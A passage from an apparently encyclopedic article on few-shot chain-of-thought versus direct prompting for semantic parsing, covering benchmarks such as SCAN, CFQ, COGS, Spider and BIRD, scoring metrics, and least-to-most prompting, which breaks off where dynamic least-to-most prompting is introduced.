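# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting for logical forms and other structured output: when intermediate reasoning helps and when it hurts

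## What it means to prompt a model for a logical form

Semantic parsing is the task of translating a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression of the sentence's meaning that a program can execute or check. The logical form may be a database query, a logical formula or a list of commands for a robot. A parse is the logical form that a system produces. The most common use of semantic parsing is answering questions from databases. Someone types a question in English, the parser translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying tables, and the database returns the answer.

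For years, building a parser meant training a model on thousands of sentences that people had paired with logical forms by hand. A user can instead give a large language model a prompt containing a few solved examples, called exemplars, and a new sentence, and the model continues the text with a parse. In direct prompting, which many papers call "standard" or "vanilla" few-shot prompting, the exemplars contain only sentences and their parses, and the model writes the parse at once. In few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, each exemplar also contains reasoning steps, and the model writes its own steps before the parse.

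Chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains on mathematical word problems, but published results on semantic parsing are mixed. Writing out intermediate steps raises accuracy on some benchmarks, lowers it on others, and leaves it unchanged on the rest. On the same benchmark, one style of steps can do better than direct prompting and another can do worse.

### The benchmarks

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the simplest benchmark in this literature. It has 20,910 navigation commands in a 13-word fragment of English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "look thrice after jump" has the parse `JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK`, because "thrice" repeats an action three times and "after" reverses the order of the two halves.

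On a random split of SCAN, the best recurrent network that Lake and Baroni trained got 99.8% of the test commands right. The harder splits test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. In the length split, the training set has the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set has the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. In the "jump" split, the training set includes "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test set has "jump twice" and thousands of other combinations. The best score was 1.2%.

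CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) applies the same idea to questions about films, people and companies. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues generated its 239,357 questions by rule for *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). Each question comes with a query to the public knowledge base Freebase, written in SPARQL, a language for querying graphs of facts. "Was M0 a screenwriter" has the parse `SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 a ns:film.writer }`, where M0 stands in for a name and `a` means "is of the type".

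The main test on CFQ uses maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. Keysers and colleagues treat each generation rule as an atom and each combination of rules as a compound. They then divide the data so that the training and test sets contain the same atoms in similar proportions but very different compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" in the test. If p is the frequency distribution in the training set and q the one in the test set, the divergence is

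D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. The small exponent on p means that the measure depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often. The three MCD splits keep atom divergence at 0.02 and reach a compound divergence of about 0.7, while a random split has zero for both. Each split has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. Networks trained from scratch scored above 97% on the random split and below 20% on the MCD splits.

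The parses in COGS are formulas of logic. "A cat smiled" becomes `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`, which means that there is a cat and a smiling event, and that the cat is the one who smiles. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a training set of 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and a generalization set of 21,000 examples that fall in those gaps, 1,000 for each of 21 cases. Some cases are lexical, such as the word "hedgehog", which appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the generalization set. Others are structural, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. For a prompted model, the training portion of a benchmark like this is only a source of exemplars.

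Unlike these three, Spider and BIRD use questions written by people. For Spider (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 11 students wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries over 200 databases. An easy question is "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?", and its parse is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`. The hardest of the four difficulty levels includes nested queries. No database appears in both the training and the test set, so a parser must handle tables and columns absent from its training data. Prompts for Spider therefore include the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. Prompting studies usually report scores on the development set, which has 1,034 questions over 20 databases.

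BIRD's databases are closer to the ones companies keep. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, collected its 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases, with 69 for training, 11 for development and 15 for a hidden test. The average BIRD database has 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 in Spider. Values are messy (a salary may be stored as text with a currency sign and commas), and many questions need outside knowledge, such as the rule that only accounts of type "OWNER" qualify for loans.

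BIRD also has annotation errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audits Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark, and a 498-question subset of BIRD, and finds wrong annotations throughout both. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day recheck of the BIRD development set that corrected 412 examples, most often by changing only the reference SQL. A wrong reference can cause a correct parse to be scored as a failure, so a gap of a point or two between prompting methods on BIRD deserves little weight.

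### How to score a parse

Exact match counts a parse as correct only if it equals the reference, which on SCAN, CFQ and COGS means the same string. When a format allows several ways to write the same meaning, this marks some correct parses wrong, such as a SPARQL query with its clauses in a different order. Keysers and colleagues found that such reorderings and harmless repetitions made up only 0.6% to 1.8% of one test set, depending on the network. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by sorting the properties in each query before comparing it with the reference.

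The effect is much larger on COGS. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, point out that COGS numbers each variable by the position of a word in the sentence, so a parse that consistently calls the cat `x_5` instead of `x_1` counts as wrong even though its meaning is the same. When they deleted the redundant `x _` before every number, a small Transformer's accuracy on one lexical case rose from 62.4% to 81.1%. Drozdov and colleagues use a version of COGS without variables, but Wu and colleagues argue that its form for "A zebra needs to walk" could be true if one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. High scores on this version therefore overstate how much meaning a model has captured.

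SQL allows still more variation. Yu and colleagues score Spider by breaking each query into clauses and comparing them as unordered sets, ignoring values such as names and numbers. Papers call this exact match too, though it is no longer string equality. The alternative is execution accuracy: run both queries and compare what comes back. If Vₙ is the result of the reference query for question n and V̂ₙ the result of the parse, then

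EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1[Vₙ = V̂ₙ]

where the bracket counts 1 for identical results and 0 otherwise.

Execution accuracy makes the opposite error, because a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. Suppose the reference asks for the names of people aged 34 or over, and the parse leaves out the age condition. If everyone in the database is at least 34, the parse still passes. Test-suite accuracy, which Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) proposed in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, avoids most of these errors by running both queries on many databases. To choose the databases, Zhong and colleagues first make near-copies of the reference query, about 94 on average, each with one change: a different constant, comparison sign or column, or a missing piece. They then generate 1,000 random databases for each schema and keep a database only if it distinguishes the reference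 from a near-copy that the databases already kept do not. On average 42 databases remain per query, and a parse must return the same result as the reference on all of them.

A parse can also pass the test suite and fail exact match. For example, one query may find unused templates with the keyword `EXCEPT` and another with `NOT IN`. They return the same rows from every database, but their clauses differ. Across 21 systems on the Spider leaderboard, Zhong and colleagues found that exact match wrongly rejected 2.6% of parses on average and 8.1% in the worst case. Scores from a single database exceeded test-suite scores by 6.5 points on average, and by 11 points on the hardest queries. Those systems date from 2020 or before. Large language models write SQL in a freer style, often assigning variables to the results of subqueries, and *SQL-of-Thought* (2025) does not use exact match for that reason.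 A score on one metric therefore can't be inferred from a score on another, even on the same questions.

### Direct and chain-of-thought prompting, formally

Let x be the new sentence, y a parse, and E a set of k exemplars (xᵢ, yᵢ). A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Under direct prompting it draws the parse from

p(y | x, E)

Chain-of-thought prompting replaces each pair with a triple (xᵢ, rᵢ, yᵢ), where rᵢ is a rationale, the reasoning text that comes before the parse. Writing E′ for these longer exemplars, the probability of a rationale and a parse together is

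p(r, y | x, E′) = p(r | x, E′) · p(y | r, x, E′)

The model first writes a rationale, then a parse that depends on it. The overall probability of a parse is the probability of each possible rationale times the probability of the parse given that rationale, summed over all rationales. Rationales therefore help only if good ones raise the chance of the right parse by more than bad ones lower it, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose 90% of a model's rationales are sound, and the model reaches the right parse 90% of the time after a sound rationale and 10% of the time after an unsound one. It is then right 82% of the time, so direct prompting is better if its accuracy is above 82%.

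The table shows one small prompt written both ways. The exemplar comes from *Exploring Chain of Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL* (Tai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), with the rationale reworded. The new question is from Spider.

| Part of the prompt | Direct prompting | Few-shot CoT prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar: schema | `student (stuid, lname, fname, age, sex, ...)` | the same |
| Exemplar: question | Show first name, last name, age for all female students. | the same |
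| Exemplar: rationale | none | Start from the student table. Keep the rows whose sex column equals F. Return the columns fname, lname and age. |
| Exemplar: parse | `SELECT fname, lname, age FROM student WHERE sex = 'F'` | the same |
| New input | The schema of a concert database, and "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?" | the same |
| What the model writes next | a parse | a rationale, then a parse |

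This rationale covers the table, then the condition, then the columns, which is the order in which a database executes the query. The SQL itself begins with the columns. Tai and colleagues chose the execution order deliberately, but the method doesn't require it. A rationale could instead split the question into smaller questions, or match the question's phrases to column names.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. With eight handwritten exemplars, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 trained for the task. Among the models of that time, only those with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited, and the gain on single-step problems was tiny or negative. Wei and colleagues also varied the content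 and position of the steps to find out what caused the gain. Their tasks covered arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. The output closest to a parse was a robot's plan, such as `find(energy bar)` followed by `pick(energy bar)`.

### Three designs under one name

Papers use "chain of thought" for at least three different set-ups, and results from one need not hold for another.

- **Steps in the exemplars.** This is the original design. Whoever writes the prompt decides what the reasoning looks like, and the model imitates it.
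- **An instruction to reason.** The exemplars remain plain pairs of sentences and parses, and the prompt adds a request to think step by step first. The model has to invent the form of the reasoning, and the exemplars show outputs that contain none.
- **Training to reason.** Developers train the model to write out reasoning before it answers, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out correct. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) cites two such systems for SQL, SQL-R1 and Reasoning-SQL.

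In the notation above, adding reasoning steps to the exemplars changes E, adding an instruction puts another condition in the prompt, and training changes the distribution p. A model trained to reason may write a long rationale even when its exemplars contain only inputs and outputs. Direct prompting prevents this only if the user can switch the reasoning off. Readers can't tell from a label such as "ChatGPT + COT", in the BIRD results of Li and colleagues, which design produced the result.

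### How a parse differs from a numerical answer

In a word problem, the rationale solves almost the whole problem. Once the model has written that 3 + 6 = 9, it only has to copy a single digit. In semantic parsing, the model still has to write the whole parse after a sound rationale, and one wrong token can make the parse wrong. Spider queries average about 21 tokens. If a model chose each token correctly 99% of the time, it would get 81% of 21-token queries entirely right, but only 37% of 100-token queries. Real parsers do better than this calculation suggests, since many tokens are nearly certain and some queries have several correct forms, but longer outputs are still more prone to error. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) found parses with unbalanced parentheses even from large models. On splits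 that test longer outputs than those in training, they also found parses that stopped too early.

Parses are also hard to produce because the names in them are often arbitrary. In CFQ, "screenwriter" becomes `ns:film.writer`, and "executive produce" becomes `ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced`. A model can't work out from the English word alone that the first name is `ns:film.writer` rather than `ns:film.screenwriter`, so the exemplars have to supply such names. The same phrase may also need different translations in different sentences. In two CFQ questions that Drozdov and colleagues compare, "a art director" becomes a relation between a person and a film in one (`?x0 art_directed M0`) and the person's type in the other (`?x1 a art_director`).

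Spider makes names easier to find because the schema in the prompt lists them, and Yu and colleagues expanded abbreviated column names into ordinary words. BIRD keeps many abbreviations. In its basketball database, for example, a question about a "center" needs the condition `pos = C`. If a rationale explains a question in plain English without mentioning these names, the model still has to find them while it writes the parse.

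## The case for writing steps that match phrases to parts of the parse

On one view, rationales help because a model writes a parse more reliably after pairing each phrase of the sentence with the clause that expresses it. Under direct prompting, the model has to work out the whole structure while writing it, and the order of the parse may have little to do with the order of the sentence. If the model lists the pairs first, each step is a short translation, and writing the parse is mostly copying.

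CFQ suits this idea well because its MCD splits test new compounds of familiar atoms. A prompt can therefore show how to translate every phrase in a question even when no exemplar combines those phrases in the same way. The model then only has to repeat these small translations and put the results together.

### Evidence from word problems

The earliest support comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested three variations of their prompt on math word problems. In the first, the model writes only an equation before its answer. In the second, it writes a row of dots, one for each character of the equation, which allows extra computation but adds no content. In the third, it answers before reasoning, so the answer can't depend on the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, got right. Problems in GSM8K take more steps than those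 in the other three collections.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (direct prompting) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer (CoT) | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots, or putting it after the answer, worked about as well as using no reasoning. So the gain seems to depend on what the model writes before its answer, not only on worked solutions in the exemplars. The dots are a weaker control because they matched the length of an equation, which is much shorter than a full rationale, and so gave the model less extra computation.

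The equation-only prompt is close to direct semantic parsing, because an equation is a simple logical form and the model has to write it straight from the question. On the easier datasets, this prompt gave most of the gain of full reasoning for SVAMP and ASDiv and about half of it for MAWPS. It gave no gain on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues conclude that those questions are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation in one step.

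Their own example is less clear. Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. With full reasoning, LaMDA worked out that 4 × 1.25 = 5, for a total of 9. With the equation-only prompt, it wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. This equation mistranslates the problem by taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. LaMDA also got the arithmetic wrong, since the equation evaluates to the correct 9. A program that scored the parse by running the equation would have marked it correct by luck.

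The failure on GSM8K therefore mixes two difficulties, and only one of them concerns parsing. The model has to calculate the final number itself, whereas a semantic parser leaves execution to a database. LaMDA's CoT score on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.8% with an external calculator, so calculation errors explain some of its failures. GSM8K problems also require the reader to infer quantities, while a CFQ question states each relation in words. Still, the ablation suggests that a model can fail to compress a long question into one formal expression yet handle it piece by piece.

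*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) reports a similar test on GSM8K with a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Accuracy was 10.1% with direct prompting, 10.0% with equations alone, 27.4% with full rationales and 21.5% with rationales that kept the words but dropped the equations. Putting false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 in the exemplars lowered accuracy by only three points. Accuracy fell much further, to 16.6%, when the rationales didn't match the questions' people and objects, as when a question about Shawn's toys came with a rationale about Teddy's cookies. For this model, matching the people and objects mattered more than getting the sums right, which is roughly what the pairing view would predict.

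### The chain-of-thought prompt for CFQ

Drozdov and colleagues built a prompt around phrase-clause pairs and tested it on CFQ with Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on code. They meant the prompt as a strong baseline for their main method, which splits a question into simpler ones before translating it.

A rationale in this prompt begins with the type of query. It then introduces a variable for each unnamed person or thing, restates the question phrase by phrase, and puts the matching clauses after each phrase. One exemplar has the question "Was M2 a film written by M4 and directed by M0's male executive producer". Its rationale has five lines, paraphrased in the left column:

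| Step, in other words | What the rationale pairs with it |
|---|---|
| This is a yes-or-no question | `count(*)` |
| M0 has an executive producer who is male; call that person ?x0 | `?x0 executive_produced M0`, `?x0 has_gender male` |
| M2 was directed by ?x0 | `M2 directed_by ?x0` |
| M2 was written by M4 | `M2 written_by M4` |
| The type of M2 is "film" | `M2 a film` |

The first line settles how the query opens. CFQ uses `count(*)` for yes-or-no questions and `DISTINCT` for questions with "who" or "what".

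The second line takes the most deeply nested phrase, which comes last in the question, and labels the unnamed producer `?x0`. One English phrase yields two clauses here, one for the job and one for the gender.

In the third line, the label shortens "directed by M0's male executive producer" to "directed by ?x0", which translates into a single clause. The fourth and fifth lines cover the writer and the word "film", and neither line needs a variable.

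To write the parse, the model puts the five clauses inside the braces of `SELECT count(*) WHERE { ... }`. They appear in alphabetical order, not in the order of the rationale, but the scoring ignores order. Apart from `SELECT`, `WHERE` and punctuation, every token of the parse is already in the rationale, so the last step is nearly as simple as copying the final number in a word problem.

Drozdov and colleagues call the pairs "quasi-alignments" because they don't have to match the exact wording of the question. Some earlier parsers used synchronous grammars, whose rules build a sentence and its parse in parallel. CFQ's variables don't fit that kind of grammar, but a rationale can introduce `?x0` wherever it is useful.

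### Where the rationales came from

CFQ contains no rationales, and Drozdov and colleagues wrote only five by hand. They had drawn 1,000 training questions at random as a pool of possible exemplars. For each question, they gave Codex the five handwritten rationales and 15 plain exemplars that shared words with the question, and Codex wrote a rationale and a parse. They kept the rationale if the parse was correct, which it was for 884 questions. The other 116 stayed in the pool as plain pairs of question and parse.

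The procedure takes little effort, but it checks only the parse, so a rationale can be wrong and still pass. One exemplar in the published prompt has the question "Was a screenwriter's British parent's parent M2". Its steps call the screenwriter `?x0` and the parent `?x1`, then pair "?x0's parent is ?x1" with `?x0 parent_of ?x1`, which makes the screenwriter the parent. Codex still wrote the correct parse underneath, but anyone who copied the clauses from the steps would have got a query with a different meaning. The handwritten rationales have slips too. One leaves the film M7 out of two of its steps but includes it in the parse.

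It is unclear how much such errors matter. False equations did little harm on GSM8K, but false rationales cut accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0% on another of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The errors in the CFQ prompt at least show that Codex did not always derive its parse from its steps. The filter also favors questions that Codex could already solve, so the hardest questions in the pool have no rationales.

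The final prompt has 15 exemplars, ten plain ones followed by five with rationales. Drozdov and colleagues mixed the two to save space, because a rationale is often at least as long as the plain exemplar. They chose exemplars that share words with the new question, giving priority to words that the exemplars already chosen did not cover. The direct prompt selects its 15 exemplars the same way, but all of them are plain.

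### Accuracy with and without the rationales

Drozdov and colleagues compared the prompts on 500 random sentences from MCD1, one of CFQ's three hard splits. They tested each prompt with greedy decoding, where Codex produces a single output by always choosing the most probable next token, and with self-consistency, where it produces several outputs and the most common parse becomes the answer. For self-consistency, they used 16 outputs, four random samples for each of four sets of exemplars.

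| | Direct prompting | CoT prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 69.8% | 75.4% | 5.6 points |
| Vote over 16 outputs | 80.8% | 87.2% | 6.4 points |

The differences amount to 28 and 32 sentences out of 500. If the two prompts' results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 points for single outputs and 4.5 points for voting. The gain with voting clearly exceeds its margin, and the gain with single outputs barely does. The true margins are probably smaller because both prompts were tested on the same sentences. Chance is also a less likely explanation because the gain is about the same size in both settings.

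### How much follows from the CFQ result

The comparison fairly tests whether five rationales improve this prompt. It is harder to tell whether pairing phrases with parts of the parse is responsible for any improvement, because the rationales also name the query type, introduce variables and make the output longer. Drozdov and colleagues did not repeat Wei and colleagues' controls, such as replacing the steps with dots or placing them after the parse.

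In a smaller experiment in the same paper, done while developing their main method, Drozdov and colleagues added a fixed set of simple questions with worked steps to the start of the prompt. Accuracy on 100 development sentences rose from 83% to 99%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fixing parses that had a type clause too many or too few. For example, the reference for a question beginning "Who was a writer, costume designer, editor..." includes `?x0 a person`, while the one for "What Dutch spouse of M2 was M0's employee and founder" does not. The worked steps may have taught Codex this convention of the dataset more than they helped it understand the questions. Drozdov and colleagues also didn't test the same exemplars without the steps, so some of the gain may have come from the extra exemplars alone.

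Drozdov and colleagues made pairing easier than it would be on the original data by spending about an hour replacing 52 Freebase names with readable ones. For example, `ns:film.film_art_director.films_art_directed` became `art_directed`, which nearly matches the phrase "art directed". Both prompts benefited, so the comparison remains fair, but the size of the gain may not carry over to databases with obscure names. The gain could be smaller there because each step is harder to get right, or larger because a rationale in an exemplar shows exactly which phrase goes with which obscure name, while the model has to infer this from a plain exemplar.

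Scoring also complicates the comparison. Before comparing a parse with the reference, Drozdov and colleagues discarded malformed clauses, renumbered variables, and chose one form for relations that have two, such as `directed` and `directed_by`. They also removed types that another clause implies. For example, CFQ's reference for "Did a male actor play M0 and play M1" omits `?x0 a actor`, because anyone who portrayed M0 must be an actor. A model that translates phrase by phrase will tend to write that clause when it reaches the word "actor". Removing it is reasonable, since the meaning stays the same, but it may help the CoT prompt more than the direct one. Drozdov and colleagues found that the whole procedure changed the scores of T5-base, a small model trained on CFQ, by only one or two points. That check is of limited use here because T5-base could learn CFQ's conventions from the full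 training set, while Codex had only 15 exemplars.

Voting over 16 outputs raised direct prompting by 11 points to 80.8%, about twice the gain from adding rationales, which reached 75.4% with one output. But voting takes 16 times as much generation, while a rationale perhaps doubles or triples the length of one output. If only one output can be generated, the rationale seems worth the extra length. When more compute is available, the choice is less obvious, because Drozdov and colleagues matched the prompts by number of outputs, not tokens. Their question-splitting method reached 94.4% on the same sentences with one greedy output for the final parse.

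All of this evidence comes from one 2022 model on one split of one artificial benchmark. Drozdov and colleagues did not try the CoT prompt on COGS. Later work on SPARQL offers some indirect support. *FRASE* (2025) adds a description to each question of the situations it mentions and the roles in them, and reports better queries from several language models, particularly for question templates absent from training. These descriptions make a question's structure explicit, but they do not list its phrases and clauses.

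### Pairing phrases with SQL

Before prompting became common, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured more directly how much correct pairs help, in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*. They took 11,276 questions about Wikipedia tables, wrote a SQL query for each, and marked by hand which words go with which part of the query. For instance, "the highest" goes with `ORDER BY ... LIMIT 1`. They then trained a recurrent network with attention, which assigns each word of the question a weight at each step. When they replaced these weights with the handmade pairs in both training and testing, the share of queries that matched the reference rose from 37.8% to 61.7%.

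That figure is an upper bound, because the annotators could see the correct query when they made the pairs. In a realistic setting, where the network trained on the pairs but had to find its own at test time, execution accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The two scores measure different things, but the gap suggests that finding the pairs is much of the difficulty. A prompted model has the same problem, since it has to write its own rationale for a new question.

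Pairs also leave part of a SQL query unexplained. Annotators could link only about half of the words in the questions to anything in the query, and only a quarter of the `AND`s to a word. As in CFQ, one phrase can need several translations. For example, "how long" sometimes means `COUNT(*)` and sometimes the difference between two columns.

*ACT-SQL* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) brought pairing to few-shot prompts for Spider. Its rationales match phrases with columns, in lines such as "According to "population", columns [district.City_Population] may be used", then list the values the query needs. A program writes these lines for the exemplars by matching each column in the reference query, except those used for grouping, with the phrase closest in meaning. Every training example can therefore have a rationale, including those a model would fail to solve. Zhang and colleagues report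 that the rationales improved GPT-3.5's accuracy and gave the best result of any prompting method on the Spider development set at the time. Unlike the CFQ steps, these name columns without specifying what the query should do with them. Tai and colleagues found that rationales whose steps follow the order of execution lowered accuracy on the same benchmark.

More recent systems often train a model on rationales instead of putting them in a prompt. In *Rationalization Models for Text-to-SQL*, Rossiello, Pham and colleagues (2025) used much the same bootstrapping as Drozdov and colleagues, but their steps are partial SQL queries that build up to the final one. With two handmade examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced rationales with a correct result for 53% of BIRD's training questions. This rose to 74% after 13 rounds of adding successful rationales as new exemplars. For the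 remaining questions, they trained a smaller model to explain the reference query, which raised coverage to 99%.

Rossiello and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without rationales. When the training data included only the 74% of questions that the large model had solved, rationales brought no overall gain, and long ones lowered accuracy by two points. When it included nearly all questions, long rationales raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.4%, a difference too small to mean much on BIRD. On the hardest queries the gain was 4.9 points, or about seven queries. This weak evidence suggests that a filter like the one behind the 884 CFQ rationales may remove the examples where written steps would be most useful.

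*SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 1.7 billion parameters to list phrases with their matching SQL fragments, such as "at least two" with `>= 2`, before writing the query. A pair enters the training data only if replacing its fragment with another of the same kind changes the query's result. This test is stricter than checking only the final parse, but a pair can pass it and still name the wrong phrase. The finished system reaches 88.7% on the Spider development set, compared with 62.9% for the untrained model. However, most of the training contrasts correct queries with near misses, and the experiments do not measure how much the list contributes by itself.

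Matching phrases to parts of the parse is still a common instruction in prompts. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), the CoT baseline has the model match every constraint in a question about cancer drug trials to an exact column before choosing comparison operators.

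## The case that splitting the problem helps more than explaining it

A rationale that pairs phrases with clauses still leaves the model to plan and translate the whole sentence in one pass. If a new sentence needs more steps than any exemplar shows, the model has to extend the pattern by itself. A competing explanation is that intermediate steps help mainly by making each problem smaller. If the model first translates a few easier sentences, the full parse only slightly extends what is already in the prompt.

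The standard form of this idea is least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It has two stages, each with its own exemplars. The model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order, and each answer joins the prompt for the next one. If s₁, ..., sₙ are the subproblems and sₙ is the original sentence, the model draws the i-th parse from

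p(yᵢ | sᵢ, E, (s₁, y₁), ..., (sᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁))

The solved pairs have the same form as the exemplars in E, so the model in effect writes extra exemplars for the current sentence. Each is a little harder than the last, though nothing checks that they are correct.

### One SCAN command, step by step

Zhou and colleagues wrote eight exemplars for splitting SCAN commands and 14 for translating them. The splitting exemplars contain no actions. One breaks "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Each translation exemplar has a command, a short explanation and the actions. For "run and look twice", the explanation gives the output of "run", then the output of "look twice", and joins the two. To save space, the outputs use Python notation, so `"LOOK" * 2` stands for `LOOK LOOK`, and a script expands the result.

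Drozdov and colleagues illustrate the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". In SCAN, "around" means turning and acting four times to make a full circle. The splitting stage produces four subcommands, and the full command comes last.

| Step | Command | New operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look right | join a turn and a look | `"TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK"` |
| 2 | look around right | repeat step 1 four times | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4` |
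| 3 | look around right thrice | repeat step 2 three times | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3` |
| 4 | walk twice | repeat a walk | `"WALK" * 2` |
| 5 | look around right thrice and walk twice | join steps 3 and 4 | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3 + "WALK" * 2` |

The final output expands to 26 actions, so the command belongs to the test set of the length split. The longest translation exemplar, "walk around left", has eight actions, and no translation exemplar combines "around" with "twice" or "thrice". But each row of the table requires only one new operation, and the prompt includes an exemplar of the same form for each operation.

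### Results on the length split

Zhou and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, including code-davinci-002, the version of Codex that Drozdov and colleagues used for CFQ. The table gives the percentage of commands translated correctly. The text-davinci-002 scores come from a random sample of 100 commands.

| Prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
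| CoT | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Least-to-most | 99.7 | 76.0 | 60.7 |

With code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting did equally well on the other SCAN splits and on the full dataset.

The CoT prompt uses the same 14 translation exemplars as the splitting prompt, including their explanations, and the direct prompt uses them without the explanations. Adding explanations alone brought no improvement, while adding the splitting stage raised the score by 83 points. Splitting also adds eight exemplars and several rounds of generation, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to extra text.

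Zhou and colleagues did not test splitting with exemplars that contain only translations. They kept the explanations in the least-to-most prompt, so it's unclear from their results whether explanations still matter once a command is split. The exact wording of the explanations seems to matter little. The exemplar for "walk around left" mistakenly describes repeating "walk around left" four times instead of "walk left". Codex reproduced the mistake when it translated "jump around left" but still wrote the right actions.

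Zhou and colleagues print five failures of the CoT prompt, and all five mistranslate a phrase with "around" and "thrice". For "walk and walk around left thrice", Codex correctly divided the command at "and", then wrote `("TURN_LEFT" + "WALK") * 4` for the second half and left out the "thrice". For "run around left thrice and run left twice", it wrote `* 3` and left out the fourfold repetition in "around". The CoT rationale split the command only once because the explanations in the exemplars go only one level down. The result shows that one level of explanation is too coarse for commands with several levels. A CoT prompt that worked through "around" and "thrice" on separate lines might have done much better, but we can't tell from this experiment.

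Codex with least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 of the 3,920 test commands, and none of those failures came from a bad split. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around". For example, it correctly translated "run around right" as `("TURN_RIGHT" + "RUN") * 4`, but then translated "run around right thrice" with `* 9` instead of `* 12`. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which puts the two halves in the wrong order. Only one translation exemplar, "walk after run", contains "after". The older code-davinci-001 had more trouble splitting commands. Of 20 failures that Zhou and colleagues sampled, seven involved a bad split, such as going from "run left" straight to "run around left twice".

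The Python notation complicates comparison with trained networks, such as Lake and Baroni's, whose best score on this split was 20.8%. A trained network has to write all 26 actions of the command above, while the prompted model writes three action names and three numbers. All three prompts share the notation, so it can't account for the differences between them. Zhou and colleagues also found that a language model could expand the expressions by itself with 99.7% accuracy.

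### Obstacles in CFQ and COGS

Splitting a SCAN command is easy because only eight words determine its structure, and they have a fixed order of precedence. Questions in CFQ and sentences in COGS have passives, conjunctions and nested clauses, so splitting them requires grammatical analysis. Math word problems are also hard to split. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and CoT prompting 60.9%. Zhou and colleagues found that Codex could solve almost all the remaining problems once a person had written the split by hand, so the main difficulty was finding the split.

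Vocabulary is another obstacle. Fourteen exemplars cover all of SCAN, but CFQ uses more than 50 types and relations, and COGS uses hundreds of verbs. The right parse for a COGS verb depends on its grammatical class, because the logical form has to mark whether the subject does something, as in "the girl smiled", or has something happen to it, as in "the glass broke". When Drozdov and colleagues told Codex to translate CFQ questions into SPARQL but gave it no exemplars, its output looked like SPARQL but was wrong for every question.

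A SCAN phrase has the same translation everywhere, but the translation of a CFQ phrase such as "a art director" depends on context, so a model that translates the phrase in isolation cannot determine which translation is correct.

### Dynamic least-to-most prompting

Drozdov and colleagues changed the method to deal with all three obstacles and called the result dynamic least-to-most prompting. It works as follows.

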